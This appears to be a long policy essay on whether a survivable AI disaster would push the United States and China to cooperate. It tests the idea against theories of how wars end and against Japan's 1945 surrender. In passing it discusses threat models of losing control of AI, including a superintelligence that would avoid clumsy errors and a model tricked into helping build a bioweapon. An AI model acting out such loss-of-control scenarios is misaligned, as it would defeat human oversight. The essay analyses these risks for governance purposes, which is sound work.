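# Would one AI catastrophe bring nations to cooperate? What the endings of wars suggest

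## The argument that an AI catastrophe would bring nations to cooperate

Many researchers, officials and company executives expect that a serious but survivable AI disaster would push rival governments, above all those of the United States and China, to control the technology together. They reason from earlier technologies. States agreed on rules for reporting nuclear accidents within months of the explosion at the Chernobyl power plant in 1986, and nuclear diplomacy began only after the United States had bombed Hiroshima in 1945. People in AI safety call such an event a warning shot and place a good deal of hope in it. Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal (2024), in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?*, noted that hope on a forum for researchers and asked which event would be convincing enough.

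The fullest version of the argument comes from Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) observes that binding agreement is nearly impossible at present. The United States can regulate its companies at home whenever it likes, so it gains nothing by binding them by treaty. China cannot accept outside inspectors who would see its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and how its developers trained them. Smaller powers want access to the technology more than they want rules for it. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than coordinating. Officials would have less time to decide, and opponents would find it harder to block a decision. The paper's examples of such crises include AI failures that cascade through financial markets and freeze them,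 misuse of autonomous weapons, and the loss of human control over an AI system.

Wilkinson and colleagues do not think the change would be automatic. Past crises often produced rules, but not reliably good ones, and the opportunity passes once attention moves elsewhere. What governments achieve after a crisis depends on what they had ready beforehand, such as institutions with a legal mandate and draft treaties that negotiators can use.

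Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one leading AI company privately regards a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate". But a government can regulate alone, and if it slows its own developers, foreign ones may overtake them. The prediction that governments would regulate therefore doesn't by itself imply that they would cooperate.

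Others accept much of the history but argue that governments should not wait for a catastrophe. The news site GMX quotes Yvette Cooper, then British foreign secretary, as writing in *Britain's place in the new world order* (July 2026) that international agreement on nuclear weapons came only after Hiroshima, and that governments cannot wait for an AI equivalent. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international AI agency now. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

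Another fear is that a disaster might turn people against AI altogether, as many turned against nuclear power. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT who was among the American and Chinese researchers calling for cooperation in June 2026, said that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". Landymore (2026), in *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"*, takes the remark to refer to this public reaction as well as the deaths.

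### Warning shots, races and grades of cooperation

A warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable to people who doubted it. Whether an event qualifies depends on whether it persuades doubters, not on how many people it harms. A disaster might kill thousands and leave everyone blaming a careless operator, while a frightening laboratory result might change minds without hurting anyone. Because warning shots succeed by definition, anyone who wants to test the expectation has to start with the disaster and then find out whether it persuaded doubters.

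An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable AI first, in which each fears falling behind if it slows down alone. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, for example, Russell says that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both said they want to stop but will do so only if everyone else agrees to. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), the historian Timothy Garton Ash distinguishes the commercial competition for profit between companies from the geopolitical competition for power between the United States and China. A disaster could ease one without easing the other. If an accident led Washington to restrain American companies, for instance, Beijing might see a chance to catch up.

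International cooperation here means joint action by states, which can take weaker or stronger forms. The weakest is a channel of communication. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend diplomatic back-channels for AI, modeled on the Cold War hotlines. Shared standards require more of governments, for example common safety tests, a duty to report accidents, or an agreed list of forbidden uses. The strongest form is limits on AI development with verification, meaning checks that the parties comply. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes a verified deal under which the United States and China would slow down and be open about what they are building. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* recommends that states work toward such arrangements through progressively stronger milestones.

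Whether the expectation comes true depends greatly on the degree of cooperation it predicts. If the United States and China set up a hotline after an AI disaster, the disaster will have brought about cooperation, even though both can keep building AI at full speed. A more demanding version says that after a survivable AI disaster the two countries would accept verified limits that they would otherwise have refused. This version could turn out false, and most people who place their hopes in a warning shot need something close to it to be true.

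### The five premises

Several things have to happen between the disaster and an agreement of that sort.

1. A survivable disaster happens early enough for governments to act on it.
2. Governments attribute it to AI.
3. Those who did not suffer it conclude that their own projects are dangerous too.
4. They respond with restraint, not with more speed.
5. They can reach a joint agreement and trust it.

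The probability that every step in this argument holds falls quickly as steps are added. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation understates the chance of cooperation if several disasters give governments several chances to respond.

Few of the people quoted here doubt that some disaster will come. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks it is only a matter of time before AI causes a catastrophe like Chernobyl, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. Garton Ash puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90 percent. The doubt is about when it will come and what kind it will be. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's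 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy error that let people switch it off in time. If so, a survivable disaster would have to come from a much weaker system. Smaller disasters may also be a poor guide to the danger ahead, because the damage an AI can do does not rise in proportion to its capability.

A related problem is attribution, which means convincing those who must act of what and who caused an event. Investigators would first have to show that AI played a material part, and private companies hold most of the records they would need. Governments would then have to agree on what about AI was to blame. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses an AI model to make a biological weapon. The companies could reply that the model had fallen into the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build an AI that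 defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that it was too stupid to notice and that the remedy is a more intelligent one. The AI race would then go on, even though everyone agreed that AI was involved.

The third premise is that onlookers, the parties in the same contest or industry that see a disaster but did not suffer it, will learn vicariously, changing their beliefs or conduct because of what happened to someone else. The argument depends more on this premise when the harm is less widespread. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, all the major economies faced bank failures and frozen credit at the same time, so hardly any major power was an onlooker. Wilkinson and colleagues count this symmetry among the reasons governments' incentives aligned. An AI disaster confined to one company or country would make every competitor an onlooker.

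The most disputed point is what onlookers would do next. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the same supplement, argues that a government that truly understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own people, would have no reason to rush, and would want a treaty and help to enforce it. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* also argues that self-preservation could make cooperation possible, even where formal regulation fails. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, disagrees. It argues that because only the winner gains supremacy while everyone shares the risk of extinction, a state may keep racing even when it considers catastrophe likely, since it regards certain defeat as worse.

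This rests on a disagreement about how governments rank two outcomes, winning alone and holding back together. A government that would rather win alone will race whatever its rival does. A government that would rather both held back, but fears being the only one to do so, will still race if it expects its rival to race. Theorists call this second situation a trust dilemma. The fourth premise holds only if the disaster moves governments from preferring to win alone to preferring that both hold back.

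Even then they may fail to agree. Two governments that would both benefit from a deal to stop can keep racing because neither can trust the other not to quietly start again later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A disaster might make both governments want verification badly, but China would still have to let someone inspect its laboratories' work.

### Hiroshima as a precedent

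The forum post *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* gives a simple version of the historical case for hope. It argues that the Cold War would have been more likely to turn into a nuclear war if no one had ever dropped an atomic bomb on a city. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, every leader knew what the weapons did, and it is hard to see how that knowledge could have made anyone more willing to use them. No comparable event has shown people the dangers of uncontrolled AI. Politicians and the public worry about jobs instead, and the author wonders whether people in a future that went well would look back on some AI disaster as the event that made the danger plain.

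The post suggests a few candidates for the least bad disaster, including a military AI and a trading system that crashes the world's financial markets. Its author has not researched the history extensively, and says that the belief about Hiroshima rests only on priors and that the post proposes no policy. If an AI disaster makes the danger plain to those in power, the author will think humanity slightly more likely to survive than before.

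The example bears on the third and fourth premises. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had suffered an atomic attack, and neither used the weapon against the other. Cooper says the same event led to international agreement, which bears on the fifth premise. People who expect a catastrophe to make nations speed up can also cite Hiroshima, since the Soviet Union responded by hurrying to build its own bomb. An older forum post, *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, retells the early nuclear age as the story of an invented country and emphasises how favourable the conditions for action were. The danger had been "realized in practice", respected experts were worried, and politicians had years to respond. The parable treats their failure to do so as a bad sign for AI.

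### The opposing argument from war

The opposing argument is based on how wars end. A state or armed group fighting a war usually stops only after its own defeat. Seeing another side lose seldom persuades it to stop, even when the loser is an ally. Japan, for example, fought on for three months after Germany surrendered in May 1945. If the competitors in an AI race behave the same way, a disaster will stop only the company or country it strikes.

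A government that has already sacrificed a lot in a contest, and still hopes to win it, can blame another party's collapse on that party's weakness or bad judgment. If the party that fell was a rival, its collapse even improves the remaining parties' chances. A government comes to see the contest itself as a mistake only when the losses are its own. This is bleak when applied to AI, because a defeated country normally survives to learn the lesson, while the last competitor in an AI race might learn it from a disaster that nobody survives. The argument mainly challenges the third premise, but it also casts doubt on the fourth, since an onlooker that sees an opening has a reason to speed up.

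Garton Ash reaches a similar conclusion without relying on how wars end. He finds the Chatham House forecast too optimistic and fears that even an AI Hiroshima would not unite humankind enough, because competition between companies and between the two great powers would prevent collective action. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* draws on the theory of how wars begin. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight when a bargain would spare both sides the damage of war. His two main reasons were that states have private information about their strength and resolve, which they are tempted to misrepresent, and that they cannot commit themselves to keeping the bargain. The essay uses both to explain how a race toward superintelligence could end in a pre-emptive war. Both are also obstacles to an agreement to slow down, which makes them relevant to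 the fifth premise.

### What evidence could test each premise

Judging whether a survivable AI disaster will come in time requires forecasts about the technology, and the history of war can't help with that. Studies of why losing sides stop fighting, and the case of Japan, show whether a side's own defeat is what ends its war. Research on whether countries learn from other countries' defeats tests the third premise more directly. The later conduct of defeated countries bears on the fourth premise, since some turn to restraint and others rearm.

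Accidents in other industries bear on attribution and the third premise, because they show how competitors and regulators explained a disaster that happened elsewhere. Catastrophes that led to international agreements, and those that didn't, bear on the fifth premise. Governments' responses to AI incidents so far bear on the second, third and fourth premises. These responses involve the technology and governments in question, but the incidents have been much smaller than the disaster described in the argument.

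## Why a losing side stops fighting

The claim that governments abandon a contest only after their own defeat concerns war termination, or how wars end. Most wars end in a negotiated settlement while both armies can still fight, so the losing side usually chooses to stop. A theory of war termination has to explain why it did not stop sooner. The two sides may have failed to make peace earlier because of what they believed about the fighting, because they could not trust a settlement, or because of what would happen to their leaders.

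### Fighting as a source of information

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses a simple model to show why a bargain that both sides prefer to war should exist. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the prize with probability p, and the war costs A the amount a and B the amount b. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both prefer any division that gives A more than p − a and less than p + b, an interval called the bargaining range. The range exists even if one state is much stronger, since the weaker one can take a smaller share. The result assumes that the states can divide the prize and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling.

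If such a deal always exists, something must keep governments from finding it. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. He thought they end because combat settles that disagreement by supplying the "stinging ice of reality" (quoted in political scientist Branislav Slantchev's review of two later books on the subject).

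Suppose, for example, that two sides are fighting over a prize worth 100, that fighting does each side 5 worth of damage, and that each side puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent. Each expects to get 60 − 5 = 55 from war, so each demands at least 55. The demands add up to 110, more than the prize is worth, so no deal can satisfy both. Then one side loses a battle and lowers its estimate to 45 percent. It now expects only 45 − 5 = 40 from fighting on, while the other side still wants 55. Those demands add up to 95, so both sides would accept any settlement that gives the winner of the battle between 55 and 60.

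The two sides still disagree at this point, because their estimates of their own chances of victory add up to 105 percent. A deal requires only that this disagreement be smaller than what the two sides together would lose by fighting on. The losing side still gives itself a 45 percent chance of victory, so it can make peace without believing it is bound to lose. Its past sacrifices don't affect the calculation, which includes only future losses and gains.

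But lowering one side's hopes is not enough. If the winner of the battle raises its estimate from 60 to 75 percent, it will demand 70. The loser still demands 40, so the two demands again total 110 and the war goes on. A battle helps to end a war when it brings the two estimates closer together, and a victor who reads too much into a success can keep that from happening.

Governments could in principle compare their estimates in negotiations and avoid the battle. Blainey blamed their failure to do so on national moods that have little to do with the facts. Fearon wanted an explanation that would hold for rational leaders too. He reasoned that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a rational disagreement must come from private information. Each side is tempted to misrepresent that information because a government that looks strong gets better terms.

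The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 illustrates the difficulty. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was good, and Japan could not reveal its plan for winning without making the plan less likely to work. Russia made no real concessions, and Japan attacked.

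R. Harrison Wagner emphasised in 2000 that fighting reveals information that negotiators cannot get by talking. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, replied that Wagner may have overstated the point, since battles are hard to interpret and an enemy's offers are informative too. In his model, the two sides take turns proposing a division. Each rejected offer leads to a battle over one military objective, and each victory moves the winner a step closer to total victory. If both sides know the odds of winning a battle, they settle at once without fighting. If one side does not know the odds, it delays agreement until it has learned more from the battles and the other side's offers. Battles can correct a false impression created by a tough offer, because a government cannot fake a victory. Fighting stops being useful, and can end, when it has little left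 to reveal. Slantchev (2006) later corrected the proposition about how long this delay lasts, because he had miscalculated the uninformed side's beliefs, so the timing in the original model deserves less confidence than the general mechanism.

One ordinary defeat leaves a good deal of room for hope, even for a government that reasons perfectly. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that its army is good enough to win seven battles in ten or only three in ten. After one defeat, it should lower its belief in the better case from 50 percent to 30 percent. A second defeat would lower it to about 16 percent, while a victory instead would return it to 50 percent.

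Most wars are short enough to fit this account. In the data that *Logics of War* (Weisiger, 2013) uses, 72 percent of wars between states ended within a year, and the median war lasted about four months. The book's case studies include the Persian Gulf War of 1991 and a war between Britain and Persia in 1856–57. Both began with a disagreement about strength or resolve, and in both the loser made concessions quickly once it recognised its mistake.

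Other evidence fits the theory less well. If leaders learned about strength as the theory describes, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes convince them that its army is better than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often changed their minds about how willing a rival was to fight. His observation concerns crises before a war, so leaders may still learn from battles what they do not learn from diplomacy. Long wars are a bigger problem for the theory. The political scientist Elizabeth Stanley pointed out that governments should not need months or years of losses to discover that they are in a stalemate.

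### Settlements that the loser cannot trust

Two sides can agree about the odds and still keep fighting. If both believe that the loser has a 45 percent chance of winning the same prize of 100 and the winner has a 55 percent chance, the loser will accept anything above 40 and the winner anything above 50, so a deal is possible. But if the winner is growing stronger, and both sides expect its chance in a later war to rise to 80 percent, that war would be worth only 20 − 5 = 15 to the loser. Once stronger, the winner could threaten war and demand new terms that leave the loser with as little as 15. The loser foresees this and fights on now, while fighting is still worth 40 to it.

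The winner could try to secure peace by offering more at the start, but this works only if the change in power is slow. Suppose the prize is income from a territory, worth 100 over the whole future, and the winner gains its advantage after the first tenth has come in. Even if the loser receives all the income until then, it has only 10. It can later hold out for a fifth of the remaining 90, or 18, less the cost of fighting, which leaves 13. The best possible offer is therefore worth 23, well below 40. In Fearon's general version, the declining side attacks whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining side's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the states give to the next period compared with the present one. A large shift in power therefore leads to war unless war is very costly or the states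 care little about the future.

This commitment problem arises even if neither side is misinformed and the winner sincerely wishes to avoid more fighting. The declining side may fight only to avoid the peace terms a stronger rival would dictate, even if it doesn't fear invasion. Fearon gives the example of Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad in a European war. The Finns refused, in large part because they didn't trust that he wouldn't use the islands to press them for more. The two countries went to war over the islands, although both governments clearly wanted to avoid fighting. A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting the source of its new strength. For this reason, European powers that gained territory in earlier centuries sometimes let their rivals make matching gains.

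Powell (2006) argued that wars over something indivisible, such as a throne, are also commitment problems. The rivals could draw lots for the throne, which would do far less damage than a war, but the loser would still have a reason to fight. States that expected a rival to gain decisive power from advanced AI would face a similar difficulty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that nobody could hold the rival to its earlier promises once it had that power.

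The political scientist Dan Reiter combined the two accounts in *How Wars End* (2009). He accepts that battlefield results lead governments to raise or lower their demands. But a government that expects its enemy to break a settlement may refuse limited terms and fight until the enemy can no longer break one, which Reiter calls absolute war. He tested the theory on more than twenty cases of governments deciding whether to end a war, including cases from the American Civil War, the wars between Finland and the Soviet Union, the Second World War in Europe and the Pacific, and the Korean War.

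One of the puzzles Reiter set out to solve is why Britain kept fighting in 1940 after France, its main ally on the continent, had fallen. If only information mattered, France's defeat should have made the British government more willing to settle, yet it refused to ask Germany for terms. Distrust explains this better than optimism does. A government that expected Hitler to break any agreement had little to gain from signing one, however poor its military prospects. Weisiger reaches a similar conclusion about the same decision. The case also shows that an ally's collapse can make victory much less likely without removing the main reason for fighting.

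Reiter counts about a quarter of all wars between 1815 and 1992 as absolute, including those in which the victor annexed the loser or imposed a new government on it. Slantchev observes in his review that this count creates a difficulty for Reiter's theory. If only the enemy's destruction reliably solves the commitment problem, the theory must explain why the other three quarters ended without it. Reiter suggests that a government may stop earlier because it loses all hope of victory, expects far greater losses if it continues, captures territory that makes a future attack harder, or finds an outside power willing to enforce the settlement. Slantchev finds these suggestions reasonable but incomplete, because they do not explain why the two sides had to fight first when they could have looked for an outside guarantor or divided the important territory without a war.

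The worst wars provide stronger evidence for the commitment account. Weisiger calculates that the 10 percent of wars that were both long and intense caused 86 percent of all battle deaths over the past two centuries. He finds that wars were unusually destructive and unusually hard to settle when the balance of military capability had shifted greatly beforehand. He uses these earlier shifts as a proxy for the shifts leaders expected, which is reasonable but does not directly measure what leaders feared.

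Weisiger also describes how distrust can grow during a war. A declining state attacks because it fears what its neighbour will do later. If the neighbour had no such plans, it concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature and will break any agreement, so it refuses to negotiate. In the 1860s Paraguay attacked both Brazil and Argentina because it feared their growing strength. It was right to fear Argentina, which remained willing to talk, but wrong about Brazil, which refused to negotiate. The attack had severely shocked Brazil, and this made a settlement harder. Over half of Paraguay's population died in the war.

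### Leaders who cannot afford to lose

A peace that is good for a country may be disastrous for the leader who signs it. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) starts from the information account, in which two sides fight until they know enough about each other to agree on how the war will probably go. He then considers what would happen to leaders who concede defeat. They might stay in power, lose power without further punishment, or lose power and face exile, prison or death.

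What happens to a leader who loses a war depends partly on the kind of government. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000) divides governments into democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. A mixed regime shuts much of the population out of power but cannot suppress opposition as thoroughly as a dictatorship can. Democratic leaders who lose a war may lose office, but they seldom go to prison for it. Dictators can often survive a modest loss. Only the leaders of mixed regimes are likely to lose power and suffer further punishment whether they lose modestly or disastrously.

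These leaders have a reason to keep fighting after their country has none. Suppose the country's chance of winning has fallen to 20 percent and the enemy offers it 30 out of the 100. Fighting on is worth 20 − 5 = 15 to the country, so it should take the offer. But the leader expects prison after any such settlement and can escape it only by winning. The leader therefore has a reason to fight on for the 20 percent chance of victory, which Goemans calls a gamble for resurrection. A worse defeat adds little to the leader's personal risk, because a modest one already brings prison.

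Goemans found statistically that wars with a losing mixed regime lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides, as the argument implies. He also followed the decisions of the German, Russian, French and British governments through the First World War, which gives some check on whether leaders reasoned in this way. The statistics alone could not show that, because mixed regimes may differ from other governments in ways that also prolong wars, such as how well their generals inform their ministers.

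Later research examined more directly what leaders have to fear. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, found that leaders concede more readily when the result matters less for their hold on office and when losing office has milder consequences. Croco argues that leaders who share the blame for a war tend to prolong it, even when it seems bound to fail. Prorok tested a similar idea on a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, using data on both government and rebel leaders. Leaders responsible for the war were less likely to end it or make concessions, and their wars more often ended in an extreme outcome. They were also more likely than other leaders to be punished when the war went badly, which suggests that their fear was realistic.

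Leaders can sometimes shift the blame for a defeat to someone else. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that wars between states that ended in defeat were shorter when the losing leader replaced the foreign minister. They take this as a sign that leaders do not always have to fight on to protect themselves. But a leader who has already decided to concede might dismiss the minister as a first step toward peace, in which case the dismissal did not cause the decision.

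Leaders of democracies may also put off a settlement because of what they could lose at home, even if they do not face prison or exile. In *Would a China War Scenario Break the Insiders' Hold?*, a review of a book by Elizabeth Saunders on American war-making, Burrows (2025) mentions that Lyndon Johnson kept fighting in Vietnam partly to protect his domestic programme in Congress.

Weisiger is less inclined to blame leaders' private interests for the worst wars. He argues that when a war serves only the leader who started it, the public eventually learns how badly it is going and then forces a settlement or a change of leader. Such wars can be long or intense, but not both. Goemans finds the opposite tendency in mixed regimes that are losing. They study somewhat different questions, since Weisiger asks what started the war and Goemans asks what keeps a losing leader in it. But they still disagree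 about how soon anyone can remove a leader who refuses to stop.

### Splits inside governments

So far this section has treated each side as having one set of beliefs or one leader who decides. Fred Iklé, an American strategist and later Ronald Reagan's undersecretary of defense for policy, questioned this in *Every War Must End* (1971). Kirkus Reviews noted his point that a single national interest is hard to define when every country has its hawks and doves. The same defeat may convince the doves that the war is lost and the hawks that the country must try harder. Peace then depends on which group prevails. The doves have the harder case to make, because they must concede that earlier sacrifices achieved little, and their opponents may call them traitors.

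*There is No New Thing Under the Sun* (Bryen, 2019) takes Iklé's main lesson to be that starting a war is much easier than ending one successfully. Some governments try to force an end by escalating, but this can backfire. Germany's decision to wage unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, for example, helped bring the United States into the war. Leaders who face a choice between surrender and destruction may also lose touch with reality, as Hitler did in his last days.

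Stanley developed a more systematic version in *Paths to Peace* (2009), one of the books Slantchev reviewed. She argues that long wars often end when the governing coalition changes. This coalition consists of the people whose agreement the government needs to stop fighting. The old coalition may benefit from the war, or may misjudge it because of poor information. It may also want peace but be unable to get its allies or domestic opponents to agree.

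Her main case is the Korean War. For its last fifteen months, the front was stalemated, losses were high, and only the question of what to do with prisoners of war blocked a ceasefire. The two sides then accepted terms much like those on offer more than a year before. Stanley argues that Stalin was benefiting from the war and was able to keep the Chinese in it because they depended on Soviet aid. After he died in March 1953, more moderate leaders took over in Moscow and the Chinese could propose peace. In Washington, Dwight Eisenhower had replaced Harry Truman, and as a Republican who openly threatened to escalate, he had more freedom to settle.

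The same war can also be used to support the other theories. Reiter attributes the deadlock to a commitment problem, because a full exchange of prisoners would have returned many more soldiers to the Communist side, which might then have been strong enough to break the peace. Slantchev knows of no evidence for this. He also asks how Stalin could have forced the Chinese to keep fighting, when a threat to cut off military aid would have meant little to a country that was making peace. He tentatively suggests a simpler explanation, that Eisenhower's threat to extend the war into China persuaded both Beijing and Moscow to reconsider.

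Changes of government are also hard to interpret because a war that is going badly can cause them, as it did when Churchill became Britain's prime minister in May 1940. If a new government comes to power in order to make peace, the deeper cause of the peace is whatever discredited the old one. Stalin's death is more useful evidence because the war did not cause it.

### What a single shock can change

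A single shock can end a war if false optimism was the obstacle to peace. The shock has to be informative enough to outweigh earlier hopes, and both sides have to interpret it similarly. In the example where each side put its chance of winning at 60 percent, one lost battle was enough because it lowered the loser's demand by 15 and left the winner's unchanged. If the opponents already agree about the odds, they learn little of use from another defeat.

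A disaster is less likely to end a war when distrust is the obstacle. In the commitment example, the loser would reject the best possible offer, worth 23, because fighting was worth 40. If a disaster cuts its present chance of winning from 45 to 35 percent, fighting is worth 30 and the loser still refuses. It accepts only if its chance falls below 28 percent. Even then, the winner's promise is no more reliable than before. The loser gives in because it is already almost as weak as it feared it would become. A smaller shock could end the war only if it also changed what made the promise unreliable, for example by bringing in an outside power to enforce the settlement.

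Bad news from the front may not persuade a leader to surrender if they expect ruin after any defeat. Any chance of victory, whether 20 percent or 5, still looks better to them than surrender. Such a war is more likely to end if someone removes the leader or offers them a safe way out. A shock can help bring about either, but the war may go on longer if the shock weakens the doves or puts more determined leaders in charge.

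Several of these obstacles can operate at once, so a government's surrender soon after a disaster does not show which obstacle the disaster removed. Historians have this problem with Japan, which faced two atomic bombings and a Soviet attack within four days in August 1945.

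## How Japan came to surrender in 1945

Japan fought on for more than a year after it had lost any real chance of winning the Pacific war, so its surrender in August 1945 is a good test of how defeat affects a government's judgment. "True defeat and surrender are two different things," the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa told Stars and Stripes, an American military newspaper, because surrender also takes political will. Some Japanese leaders were looking for a way out by early summer. Others accepted the Allied terms only after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion, and a few never thought Japan should accept them.

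### Who had to agree

In its last months, the war was run by the six men of the Supreme Council for the Direction of the War, which historians call the Big Six. They were Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki, Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo, Army Minister Korechika Anami, Navy Minister Mitsumasa Yonai, and the chiefs of staff of the army and navy, Yoshijiro Umezu and Soemu Toyoda. All except Togo were serving or former generals and admirals. The council could adopt a policy only if all six agreed, so any one of them could block a surrender. A deadlock prolonged the war because fighting on needed no new decision.

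American Heritage's *What Were the Japanese Thinking?* describes further obstacles. Under the constitution of 1889, the armed forces answered to the emperor, not the civilian government. The army and navy chose their own ministers, and the cabinet fell if either minister resigned, so the army could bring down any government that tried to make peace. Politicians had reason to fear for their lives, since officers and their civilian supporters had killed two prime ministers between 1921 and 1936.

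Emperor Hirohito was supreme in theory, but in practice he approved what his officials put before him, a custom that protected him from blame when policies failed. He asked shrewd questions and sometimes urged a course of action, but his officers often ignored him. Nobody else had the authority to break a tie, yet he had taken personal charge only once, to suppress an army revolt in 1936.

### Saipan, Tokyo and Okinawa

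American forces captured the island of Saipan in July 1944, which put Tokyo within range of their new B-29 bombers. The defeat discredited Hideki Tojo, the prime minister who had taken Japan to war with the United States, and senior politicians forced him to resign that month. The change of prime minister did not bring peace, because the army still had confidence in the war and kept its veto under his successor.

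In February 1945, Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister, urged Emperor Hirohito to end the war, fearing that defeat would lead to a communist revolution. Hirohito was not ready to do so. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of American and Japanese documents, cites the historian Herbert Bix's view that the emperor spent months hoping for one last victory that would bring better terms.

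On the night of 9–10 March, American bombers burned down much of eastern Tokyo. The usual estimate is about 100,000 deaths, more than the atomic bomb caused immediately at Hiroshima. No member of the leadership is known to have changed his mind about the war because of the raid. That same month, the government announced that men aged 15 to 60 and women aged 17 to 40 would belong to a militia for the final battles.

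*The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa, 2007) explains why civilian deaths on this scale had so little effect. The leaders were prepared to sacrifice millions more people to save the *kokutai*, or national polity. Some took this to mean the survival of the imperial house, and others the emperor's sacred authority and the political order built on it. Heavy civilian losses worried the men around the emperor mainly because a desperate population might rise up against the throne.

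The Americans landed on Okinawa on 1 April and fought there until late June. *Japan's Surrender*, a chapter of an official US Army history, calls the island "the last military barrier to Japan Proper". Suzuki became prime minister during the first week of the battle, and Germany surrendered in May, but the Japanese army's position did not change. The fighting led Chester Nimitz, the senior American admiral in the Pacific, to tell his superior privately on 25 May that he could no longer support an invasion of Japan.

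Japanese planners were counting on reactions like his. Their strategy, *Ketsu Go* ("Operation Decisive"), assumed that the Americans would be too impatient to starve Japan into surrender and would invade. If the defenders could defeat the first landing, or at least inflict terrible casualties, the planners expected Washington to offer a negotiated peace. An imperial conference approved this strategy in June. According to Richard Frank, in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War* (2015), the conference also rejected every other way of ending the war. The leaders had staff papers before them that forecast a food shortage severe enough to threaten much of the population.

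The plan was cruel but militarily plausible. Japanese planners worked out how far American fighters could fly from Okinawa and correctly concluded that the Americans would land in southern Kyushu, where the invasion was set for 1 November. By August, the Japanese army had fourteen divisions on the island, while the Americans had originally expected six by the invasion date. Japan had also collected more than 10,000 aircraft, about half for suicide attacks. In late July, the intelligence chief of General Douglas MacArthur, who was to command the invasion, warned that the attackers might soon no longer outnumber the defenders.

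To keep fighting, the Japanese leaders therefore only had to believe that one more battle would lower the American demands, not that they could win the war. Bargaining accounts of how wars end describe the same reasoning. News of further losses elsewhere did little to weaken that belief. It would fail only if the Americans found a way to defeat Japan without invading, or if the army lost the means to fight the battle.

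For nearly half of 1945, Hirohito supported the strategy of fighting a decisive final battle. Then inspectors he had sent out reported that preparations for it were far behind, and Konoe urged him to put more effort into diplomacy. By July, he was pressing his government to negotiate. He had lost some of his faith in the battle, but he was not yet willing to accept the Allies' terms.

### The approach to Moscow and the Potsdam Declaration

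The Soviet Union was still neutral toward Japan, and Togo hoped it would mediate. On 13 July American codebreakers read a message showing that the emperor wanted this too. Konoe was to go to Moscow as his envoy. The army liked the approach because it hoped talks would help keep the Soviets out of the war, so men who disagreed about surrender could support the same diplomacy.

Naotake Sato, the ambassador in Moscow, told Togo that there was "no chance whatever" of winning the Soviets over (Hando, 1968, *Japan's Longest Day*). Neither man knew that Stalin had already promised Roosevelt and Churchill at Yalta that he would attack Japan within two or three months of Germany's defeat. Sato also kept asking what terms Japan would accept. Togo could not answer, because the Big Six had none. They had tried to discuss terms only once before Hiroshima, and the discussion collapsed when Anami insisted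 on starting from the premise that Japan had not lost.

The United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July. They demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan refused. They also promised that occupying troops would leave once the Japanese people had freely chosen a peaceful government. The declaration did not mention the emperor. Togo wanted to study it carefully while Japan waited for Moscow's answer, and the government put off a decision. But Suzuki told reporters that Japan could only ignore the declaration, using the word *mokusatsu*, and the Americans took this as a refusal.

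The declaration moved nobody closer to surrender. American Heritage reports that Suzuki and Yonai, two of the more moderate members of the council, read its promises as a sign that American resolve was weakening. If so, the Allies' concessions gave them more reason to wait.

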